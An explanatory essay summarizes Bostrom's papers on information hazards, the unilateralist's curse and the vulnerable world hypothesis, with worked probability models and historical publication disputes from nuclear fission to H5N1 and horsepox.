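# The Unilateralist's Curse, information hazards and the vulnerable world hypothesis

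## What do the three papers say, and how are they linked?

The three papers are about what can go wrong when people make and share discoveries. An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. The unilateralist's curse is that when each member of a well-meaning group can act alone and relies on their own judgment, the group tends to take harmful steps too often. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the present world order changes in basic ways.

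The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, wrote the papers on information hazards (2011) and the vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) alone. He wrote the 2016 paper on the unilateralist's curse with Anders Sandberg, a fellow of the same institute, and Thomas Douglas, a moral philosopher at Oxford.

Universities and learned societies mostly assume that more knowledge is better. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the exceptions. A few are already widely accepted, such as courts keeping some facts from juries and firms guarding trade secrets. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition includes possible spread, even an unpublished weapon design can be a hazard. The paper does not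 cover harm from false information.

Bostrom classifies information hazards by the form in which the information travels and by its effect. Three of the forms bear directly on dangerous discoveries. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. An attention hazard is the added risk from pointing to a dangerous idea. Bostrom argues that this can do further damage even when the idea is already public, because anyone planning harm must search a vast range of possible methods, and other people's worries narrow that search. For example, if defenders concentrate their discussions on viral attacks, an adversary can infer that viruses are a promising place to look.

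One of the effects is a development hazard, which arises when progress in some field gives people new capabilities that have bad consequences regardless of who is competing with whom. Many physicists of the early twentieth century entered their profession for the joy of discovery, then found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A norm hazard arises when true information undermines a social norm that survives only because people expect one another to keep to it. For example, people benefit from being honest where corruption is rare. If they learn that everyone around them takes bribes, they have less reason to stay honest, and a whole society can slide into a worse state.

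Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, and he is not arguing for secrecy. He does not try to measure how common or serious the harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He also suggests that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry might itself be a norm hazard, the risk that making convenient exceptions would weaken the habit of truthfulness.

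Knowing that information is hazardous leaves open who gets to decide whether to release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with the example of a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences, but it could also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the group think the risk is too great. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

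These scientists are in a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can carry out or block an initiative regardless of what the others want. Blocking is included because it creates the same problem in reverse. For example, any one of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four think beneficial.

The curse follows from ordinary error. Suppose that every scientist cares only about the common good and independently estimates the value of publishing. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If publishing would do more harm than good, most of the scientists may see this, but one who overestimates its value by enough will publish anyway, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. The outcome depends on the most optimistic member, so the group can be biased towards publishing even if no individual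 is. Bostrom and colleagues show this with a simple probability model. They propose a principle of conformity, under which people in a unilateralist situation should act alone less often, by just enough to remove the bias.

The unilateralist's curse applies to far more than information. The paper's other opening examples are a sports player who gives away a surprise party and a nation that cools the planet with sulphate aerosols after nineteen others have decided against it. The curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about how to serve it, so it does not cover someone who releases the virus hoping that others will use it as a weapon.

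In the third paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where the balls are possible ideas, discoveries and inventions. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. He counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technology, as well as machines, so a black ball could be just a piece of knowledge.

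Put loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The precise version has a condition at each end. If technological development continues, then civilization will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features, all of which he finds in the present one:

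- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
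- Motives differ widely. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom also sets a threshold for "devastation", which means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. He notes that such a death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, as a share of population, and that world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He deliberately set the threshold well below the total destruction that the image of the black ball suggests, because he wants to know whether the harm would be great enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and harm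 short of extinction could be.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In type 1, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few actors who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. This might have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In type 2a, powerful actors could devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so, as the superpowers would have had in the Cold War if whoever struck first could escape retaliation. In type 2b, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating, as it would be if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is. In type 0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and adequately coordinated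 people acting in good faith cause a catastrophe by accident, for instance with a physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the hypothesis contains an "unless" condition. Much of the paper is about the surveillance and global governance needed to meet that condition.

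### How the papers refer to one another

Most of the documented links between the papers are in notes. In the last note of the 2011 paper, Bostrom thanks Tom Douglas and Anders Sandberg, among others, for comments and discussions, so both of his later co-authors knew the typology early. Their joint work began well before 2016. The Oxford Martin School lists a working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), with the date January 2013, and its abstract already contains the curse and the principle of conformity.

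In the published version of "The Unilateralist's Curse", information hazards complicate the natural remedy for disagreement about a risky step, which is to pool data and reasoning. Bostrom and colleagues observe that disclosure may itself be the step in dispute, "such as when information hazards are associated with disseminating relevant data", and they include the 2011 paper among their references. In the HIV case, for example, a scientist who consults widely about whether to reveal the virus reveals it to everyone consulted.

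Bostrom's 2019 paper cites both earlier papers in a passage about a government that tries to suppress an easy way of making nuclear weapons. Note 8 cites the 2011 paper for the point that the government could not explain its ban in any detail without creating an information hazard. Note 10 cites the 2016 paper for the point that even a very unwise decision, such as publishing the weapon's design, is likely if enough people could each make it alone. Much later, in note 41, Bostrom cites the 2011 paper again and warns that assessing risks can increase them by creating information hazards.

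The unilateralist's curse and information hazards help explain why secrecy would probably fail to contain a type-1 technology. Neither idea is part of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which could be true for other reasons, such as a type-2b problem in which every relevant fact is public and harmless to know. The 2019 paper's acknowledgements include Sandberg but not Douglas. Douglas co-wrote only the paper on the curse, so the typology of information hazards and the vulnerable world hypothesis should not be attributed to him.

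### Douglas and dual-use research

Douglas came to similar questions through medical ethics. He trained as a doctor in New Zealand, completed a doctorate in philosophy at Oxford in 2010, and is now Professor of Applied Philosophy and Director of Research at the Oxford Uehiro Institute. His recent work is mostly about interference with people's bodies and minds, but between 2010 and 2014 he wrote several pieces on dual-use research, which people could use for good or harm.

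In the earliest paper, *Synthetic biology and the ethics of knowledge* (2010), Douglas and the philosopher Julian Savulescu ask the reader to imagine a call from an old friend, a biologist who has found a cheap way to make synthetic viruses on obsolete machines. Publishing the method could bring new treatments to poor countries. But every major military and terrorist group has such machines, and a single malevolent user could make enough vaccine-resistant smallpox to devastate humanity. Douglas and Savulescu argue that most bioethicists would have no considered advice to offer. Research ethics had dealt with how scientists treat their subjects and whether a study would produce knowledge at all, but had largely neglected whether anyone should produce or spread that knowledge. They call for an "ethics of knowledge" to address this question. According to the Oxford Uehiro Institute's *Synthetic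 Biology* page, President Obama's bioethics commission included the article in the briefing book for a meeting in July 2010.

The article adds an argument about duty and oversight to Bostrom's typology. Douglas and Savulescu describe three regimes: leave scientists to deal with misuse as they see fit, require them to assess the risk but let them respond as they choose, or require an independent body to consider certain projects before anyone funds, undertakes or publishes them. They do not pick one, but they reject the view that, because the blame for misuse lies with the user, it is irrelevant to the ethics of making a discovery. They argue that a scientist might deserve no blame for what others do and still have been wrong to proceed.

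Another of their replies comes close to the idea of the black ball, nine years before "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Some people defend risky science because they think knowledge is valuable in itself. Douglas and Savulescu answer that knowledge that would make the destruction of humanity "both inexpensive and technically easy" is at least conceivable, and that no intrinsic value could outweigh such a risk. Their argument needs only the possibility of such knowledge, and they don't claim that it is there to be found. They close with the case of *The Progressive*, the American magazine that published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979. The 2016 paper recounts this case in very similar words, which suggests that Douglas brought it to the collaboration.

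The article left open how to weigh benefits against misuse. In 2013, Douglas's *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* tested one method on an invented example. A scientist is deciding whether to study how a flu virus could be made to spread between people through the air. The project has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. Its expected value in lives is 0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500. Doing nothing has an expected value of zero, so by this method the scientist should not pursue the project.

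The answer is very sensitive to the second probability. A colleague who put the chance of an attack at 2 per cent would get +500 and go ahead. The unilateralist's curse begins with honest disagreements like this, although it cannot arise in Douglas's simplified example, where he stipulates that nobody else could make the discovery. He drops that stipulation for real cases, where someone else may produce the same knowledge anyway, so the scientist is exchanging one gamble for another.

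Many scientists have declined to make any such calculation. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) examines the view that they may ignore how others are likely to use their findings. Douglas thinks the best argument for this view is that society works more efficiently when regulators assess the uses of research and scientists do the science, much as lawyers fight for their own clients and leave the legal system to ensure that verdicts are generally just. He objects that regulators are not doing their part, since most ethics committees and funders do not consider misuse. Even if they were, he argues, asking scientists for at least a cursory assessment in the rare cases where the danger is clear and severe would take little effort and might prevent a great deal of harm.

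Douglas tentatively concludes that individual scientists must sometimes judge the likely uses of their own work. This is in slight tension with the paper on the curse, in which people cause the problem by judging for themselves and then acting alone. But Douglas defends a duty to assess, which a scientist can fulfil while leaving the final decision to others.

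## How does a dangerous discovery spread when many people can act alone?

A dangerous discovery does harm in two stages, first when somebody releases it and then when somebody uses it. The paper on the unilateralist's curse covers the first stage, where a person who means well misjudges the consequences. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" covers the second, where a person wants the destruction or doesn't mind it. Bostrom describes both stages in a story about nuclear weapons that are easy to make, but neither paper combines them in a single calculation.

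### Release by people who mean well

Bostrom and colleagues model N people who can each take some step, such as publishing the genome of a pathogen. The step has a true value V*, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows V*, so each person estimates it with a random error d and acts if the estimate, V* + d, is above zero. The errors are independent and share a cumulative distribution function F(x), which is the chance that an error is at most x.

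When V* is negative, a person goes wrong only if the error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero. The chance of that is p = 1 − F(−V*). Each person holds back with probability 1 − p, and all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V* = −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error. Then p, the chance that any one person gets the decision wrong, is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one person gets it wrong is about 50 per cent for four people, 58 per cent for five, 82 per cent for ten and 97 per cent for twenty.

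When each member of a group can act alone, the group errs mostly by acting when it shouldn't. If the step were as good as it was bad in the first example (V* = +1), each person would still have a 16 per cent chance of misjudging it. But a group of five would lose the benefit only if all five misjudged it, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Bostrom and colleagues point out in the notes to their 2013 working paper that evenly balanced individual errors give a lopsided result for the group.

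The same notes contain a short proof that P rises towards certainty as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit too low for anyone to mistake the step for a good one. But the rise can be slow. An even chance of a wrongful release takes about 500 people at V* = −3 and about 22,000 at V* = −4. A small group of careful colleagues is therefore fairly unlikely to reveal a secret whose release would clearly be terrible. The risk is higher when the step is only moderately bad, the group is very large, or estimates vary widely.

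Economists already knew this pattern from auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. With ten bidders and normally distributed errors, the average estimate will usually be close to the truth, but the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The winner therefore tends to overpay, and by more when there are more bidders.

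Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as a moral analogue of the winner's curse in auctions. A bidder is trying to make a good purchase for themselves, while the unilateralist is trying to serve everyone. A bidder who overpays also bears the loss and can bid lower next time, whereas a scientist who wrongly releases a pathogen's genome imposes the loss on other people and may get no second chance.

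"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also contrasts the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why large groups can judge well. Independent errors tend to cancel in an average or majority vote, so a bigger jury does better. With the numbers above, a majority of five people would wrongly favour the step only about 3 per cent of the time. In a unilateralist situation, a bigger group does worse because the most extreme estimate decides whether the step is taken.

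All these figures assume that people's errors are independent, but real colleagues read the same journals and often rely on the same risk assessment. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a note that real agents' information is probably not independent, and that allowing for this would take a far more complex model. In a simple variant, shared errors make a wrongful release less likely. Suppose half the variance in each person's error comes from a source they all share and the other half is private. At V* = −1, the chance of a wrongful release drops from 58 to 41 per cent with five people, and from 97 to 65 per cent with twenty. If the errors are entirely shared, the chance stays at 16 per cent however large the group, because everyone makes the same error.

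Correlated errors weaken the curse, but if the shared risk assessment is much too optimistic, everyone makes the same mistake and a vote among them will not reveal it. Five people with identical errors would also all pass up a beneficial action 16 per cent of the time, compared with once in 10,000 if their errors were independent.

A general lean towards caution does little to protect a large group. If everybody underrated the step by one unit, p would fall to 2.3 per cent, and a group of five would go wrong about 11 per cent of the time, less often than one unbiased person. A group of a hundred would still go wrong 90 per cent of the time.

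The model also assumes that one person's decision leads directly to its consequences. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often intervene. His example is a researcher who finds a promising anti-malaria molecule that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on to the next stage of development, even if a more cautious rival would not, because drug development has many later stages designed to find such dangers.

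Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for very unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has no such protection yet. Very unlikely disasters are particularly difficult because there is little data about them, so people have to rely on models that give different results. In the formula, doubling the standard deviation of the errors raises the chance that at least one of five people makes a wrongful release from 58 to 84 per cent.

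Publishing a dangerous recipe has most of these features and is also irreversible. Bostrom and colleagues give an older example of an irreversible act. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### Use by people who mean harm

Once the recipe is public, the number of people who would use it matters more than the number who would misjudge it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no punishment would deter them. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate is exactly one in a million and that ten million people have the means to use some weapon. The expected number of users is ten. The chance of at least one is more than 99.99 per cent, by the same formula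 as before with one in a million as p and ten million as N.

Halving the residual lowers the expected number of users to five, but the chance of at least one is still about 99 per cent. Reducing the number of people with the means lowers the risk much more. If only 10,000 people could use the weapon, the chance of at least one user would be about 1 per cent, and halving the residual would halve that risk. This is why Bostrom sees some value in screening laboratory staff during the first few years of a dangerous technology, before it becomes easy enough for everyone to use.

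This example assumes that a single user is enough to devastate civilization, but in general nobody knows how many it would take. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be roughly as likely to let them kill a million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. From this he concludes that halving the residual would plausibly cut the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent.

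He doesn't show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. One in a million of the world's population is about 8,000 people. Halving that number prevents devastation only if the number of attackers required lies between 4,000 and 8,000. If it takes fewer, the remaining 4,000 are enough, and if it takes more, the original 8,000 were already too few. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 1 to 8,000 covers 3.9 powers of ten, and the range from 4,000 to 8,000 covers 0.3, or about 8 per cent of the total. The result depends heavily on the assumption that all orders of magnitude are equally likely. If there is reason to think that devastation would take thousands of separate attacks, shrinking the residual should help more.

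The more damage a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to carry out an attack. If they produce one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not count as a type-1 vulnerability. If they produce a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

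The number of people willing to attempt a catastrophic attack may also grow. Their possible motives, according to Bostrom, include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He expects the idea to become much more prominent after the first attack. Attackers' decisions would then be correlated, and here correlation could make matters worse because one attack might prompt others.

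### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

Bostrom's main illustration is the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Irritated, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

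Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists are bound to have the same idea. If he asks them to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, but explaining would reveal the discovery to more people. Meanwhile, physics advances, and before long any inventive science student could work it out.

Suppose Leo Szilard wins over Albert Einstein, and together they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government facilities. The government closes university physics departments and starts security checks. Many physicists lose their jobs and are left wondering what the secret could be. They can infer from the ban that there is something to find, so the ban is an attention hazard in the sense of Bostrom's 2011 paper.

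Bostrom then describes several ways the secret could get out. Some of the physicists work it out and tell colleagues to impress them. Someone who opposes the ban publishes the secret, perhaps to show that the ban is ineffective or because they think the benefits of openness outweigh the risks. Careless or disgruntled employees of the government laboratories leak it, and spies carry it abroad. Even if nobody in the United States talks, scientists in other countries discover it for themselves.

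Only the lone publisher clearly fits the unilateralist's curse. The boastful physicist wants status, the spy serves a foreign government, and the scientist abroad may not know that there is a secret to keep. Eliminating the curse would therefore not prevent most of these leaks. But because of the curse, a government could not solve the problem by trusting only conscientious people.

Releasing such a weapon looks so bad that hardly anyone should misjudge it, so it is unclear why even one person would publish the secret. Two features of the story make the mistake more likely. First, the ban leads a large group of people to try to guess the secret, and when V* is far below zero, the formula gives a substantial chance of release only if the group is large. Second, someone who knows the weapon is dangerous might still publish, believing that the secret will come out anyway and that publishing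 it makes little difference.

In the second stage, the government tries to remove the ingredients. Metal is too widespread to eliminate, and although the government can ban glass and seize batteries, glass shards remain everywhere and people hide what they have. Nihilists, extortionists and people who are just curious destroy many cities. Hundreds of such people could devastate civilization without coordinating, though none could do it alone. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build more of them, and survivors pass the knowledge down to whoever rebuilds.

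### Which vulnerabilities the curse helps to explain

People can cause a catastrophe through error, malice or self-interest. A mistaken person wants what is best for everyone and might stop if they knew more. Better information would not stop a malicious person and could make them more dangerous. A self-interested person may understand the harm and go ahead anyway, because they get the benefit and most of the harm falls on others.

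Bostrom connects the curse to his typology only in the note on publishing weapon designs. Any other link to the four types is inferred from his definitions. In type 1, malicious people do the damage, and the curse helps explain how they get the means to do it.

Type 2 vulnerabilities depend on incentives, so the curse explains little about them. Bostrom observes that it would not be very alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million such actors would choose to. It becomes alarming when ordinary leaders have a strong reason to strike, such as fear that the other side will strike first. In type 2b, people in a badly warming world need not misjudge anything to keep driving cars, and would do so even if they all agreed about the climate.

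By definition, Type 0 vulnerabilities don't involve the unilateralist's curse. The people who cause these accidents would go ahead even if they were adequately coordinated, whereas in a typical case of the curse, a group that decided together would have held back.

The typology has no obvious place for a catastrophe caused by someone who means well. This could happen if the lone nation in the 2016 paper's geoengineering example acted without malice or a selfish incentive, even though the twenty nations would have refrained if they had decided together. Bostrom warns against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate alone, but he doesn't say which type this case would be. Gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, raise a similar problem. Bostrom and colleagues note that one person could act alone either by publishing the method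 or by releasing the organism, so a well-meaning person could also carry out the second stage.

A race to build advanced AI can involve all three kinds of actor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that even developers who try to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. It adds that fear of a rival could push careful developers to cut corners, and that a malevolent actor might gain a decisive advantage.

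The curse also has a reverse case, which has been called its "flipside". If one state found a way to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, and shared it, other states would probably adopt it, because no state wants its rivals to lose control of such a system. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

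This matches the model when V* is positive, because one person acting is enough and more people make success more likely. But unlike a harmful secret, which spreads without anyone's cooperation, a safety method works only if others use it. Rendall and colleagues themselves say that powerful AI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. A state afraid of losing the race might not use a shared method if it slowed its users down.

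### Is destructive power spreading to small groups?

The second stage matters only if individuals and small groups can acquire enormously destructive weapons. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. He acknowledges that Bostrom doesn't claim the world is in fact vulnerable. But many people in the technology industry were saying at the time that guns, bombs, germs, planes and computer hacking were making small groups more dangerous, and Hanson had not yet seen a data series that showed this for any of them.

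Hanson later added two supporting quotations. In the first, from 2012, the writer Kevin Kelly said that a person working alone could kill no more people than a lone person could 200 or 2,000 years ago. The second came from Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the curse. He had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found that it rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

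Rendall and colleagues cite more recent warnings from analysts who fear that AI could help states or non-state actors invent new biological weapons. These are forecasts of what AI may make possible, whereas Hanson was asking for a record of what small groups had already become able to do.

The objection weakens the claim that the danger is already growing steadily. It has less force against the vulnerable world hypothesis, which requires only one sufficiently bad discovery in the future. In the "easy nukes" thought experiment, a chart of the damage small groups could do would have shown nothing unusual until someone combined the glass, metal and battery. But if the past shows no trend, it is also little help in judging how likely such a discovery is, so the case for worrying about one has to rest on what biology, physics and computing might make possible.

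## What happened when people had to decide whether to publish?

Scientists and editors have had to decide whether to publish potentially harmful information many times since 1939. An episode is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse only if several people could have released the information, most of them thought it better not to, the one who released it meant well, and the release did more harm than good. The historical record rarely establishes all four conditions, because people who consider releasing information and decide against it usually leave no record of that decision, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the information had stayed secret.

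The known episodes are also few and unrepresentative, because successful secrecy leaves little public record and disputes that reach the newspapers are easy to find. Bostrom and colleagues write that it is "perhaps too soon to say" whether the decisions in their nuclear examples were mistakes. They think the introduction of rabbits to Australia is a clearer case.

### Fission and the hydrogen bomb

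The real Leo Szilard had more success than the one in Bostrom's thought experiment. Early in 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, physicists in New York and Paris were racing to learn whether it could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard feared a German bomb and asked both groups to keep their results secret. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, disliked the idea and thought a bomb unlikely, but agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team published in March. The Columbia physicists then released their own results, since their silence no longer protected anything. Within days of a second French paper in April, scientists in Germany alerted their government.

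This is close to the pattern in the model, because one group decided for everyone. But the French team also wanted credit for the discovery. One of them took the first paper to Le Bourget airport himself so that it would reach the journal in London sooner.

Szilard had more success in 1940. Under pressure from colleagues, Fermi withheld a measurement that would have helped anyone designing a reactor, and the physicist Gregory Breit organized a committee through which American journals held back papers on fission. German physicists made a similar measurement themselves, got a misleading result and relied on a much scarcer material. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

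Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, made a similar discovery in 1939 and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his coauthors credit this disclosure with starting Britain's bomb project. Most historians give more weight to a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in March 1940, so Rotblat's decision may have changed little. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. His case shows that a well-meaning person can misjudge the value of disclosure, though it doesn't show that a more cautious group would have done better.

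In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb for themselves. They believed that secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending this secrecy was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. In March the American government won a temporary court order blocking publication. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that covered much of the same ground. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published its article in November. There is no public evidence that any country built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help.

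The governments that had the secret had all chosen to keep it. But the magazine's staff did not get it from any of them. Anyone who could work it out could publish it, and there were many more such people than governments. The court case probably added to their number, because people like Hansen learned from it that there was something worth finding.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists made an earlier and more orderly decision about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The basic method had already been published, so scientists had to decide whether to do the experiments. Any laboratory with the skills could have gone ahead, but none is known to have broken the moratorium.

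In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Some, including James Watson, thought the restrictions were unnecessary. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that the most hazardous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

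Of these cases, this one comes closest to the principle of conformity in practice, since scientists who thought the experiments safe still waited for a collective decision. Conditions were favourable because the field was small, many of its members knew one another, and the pause lasted only months. The organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the conference did not have to deal with malicious users. The experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared, so the moratorium may have delayed useful research without preventing a disaster.

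### Mousepox, influenza and botulinum toxin

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies Bostrom's 2011 definition to three later disputes. One of its five authors, Anders Sandberg, also co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse.

In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that they had made a mousepox virus able to kill vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone might use the same approach to defeat the smallpox vaccine. The researchers could have kept the result to themselves, and the Australian government also considered whether to publish it. The government judged publication safer, largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing the danger.

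Scientists still disagree about whether that was right. Some thought the information could only do harm. Others said the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox. Another group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. If other people could have predicted the result, keeping it secret would have given less protection than it seemed to.

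Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of researchers who got an alarming result, destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, some scientists did hold back, as the model assumes. But nobody can count such cases, so nobody can say how often restraint works or how unusual the Australian decision was.

The influenza dispute began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method, and both submitted papers to journals. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. Influenza researchers paused similar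 experiments, and the Dutch government tried to use export controls to restrict publication. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full by the middle of the year.

Opponents thought publication would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a dangerous strain. Supporters answered that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. H5N1 had killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections since 2003, or 53 per cent. The true fatality rate is probably lower, because mild cases often go unconfirmed, but even a far lower rate could be alarming. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of about 2.5 per cent.

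Fouchier had already announced the result before anyone proposed secrecy. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late public argument over secrecy can advertise the information, show attackers which methods experts fear, and reward people who want notoriety. The H5N1 dispute advertised the information by bringing a specialized result to the attention of newspaper readers around the world. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples of the danger of showing concern. Japan took the Geneva Protocol's repudiation of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American worries about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

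No known attack has used the H5N1 results. The main consequence was a change in policy. Klotz and Koblentz recount that, after six years of debate, the US health department issued new rules in December 2017 for deciding whether to fund similar experiments. Even if publication was a mistake, it would be a collective one and so a poor example of the curse, because two research groups, two journals, an advisory board and several governments all took part in the argument.

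The decision to withhold the genetic sequence of botulinum toxin H was probably too cautious. In 2013 researchers reported it as a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. They asked to publish without the sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment was available. This made the toxin harder to misuse, but it also meant that fewer laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

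Only one group had the sequence, so this was not a case of one person overruling the rest. But the case shows that withholding information can hide a mistake about how dangerous it is. Lewis and colleagues think that the worst plausible outcome was a new terror weapon, not a global catastrophe, and that wider disclosure might have done more good than harm.

### Horsepox

Gregory Lewis, the lead author of that paper, explicitly applied the curse to the synthesis of horsepox. David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, had assembled the virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox, so critics feared that the work would help someone recreate smallpox. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asks whether this was a case of one scientist out of 100 pursuing research that ought to be left alone. If each of 100 scientists independently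 had a 1 per cent chance of making that mistake, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would make it.

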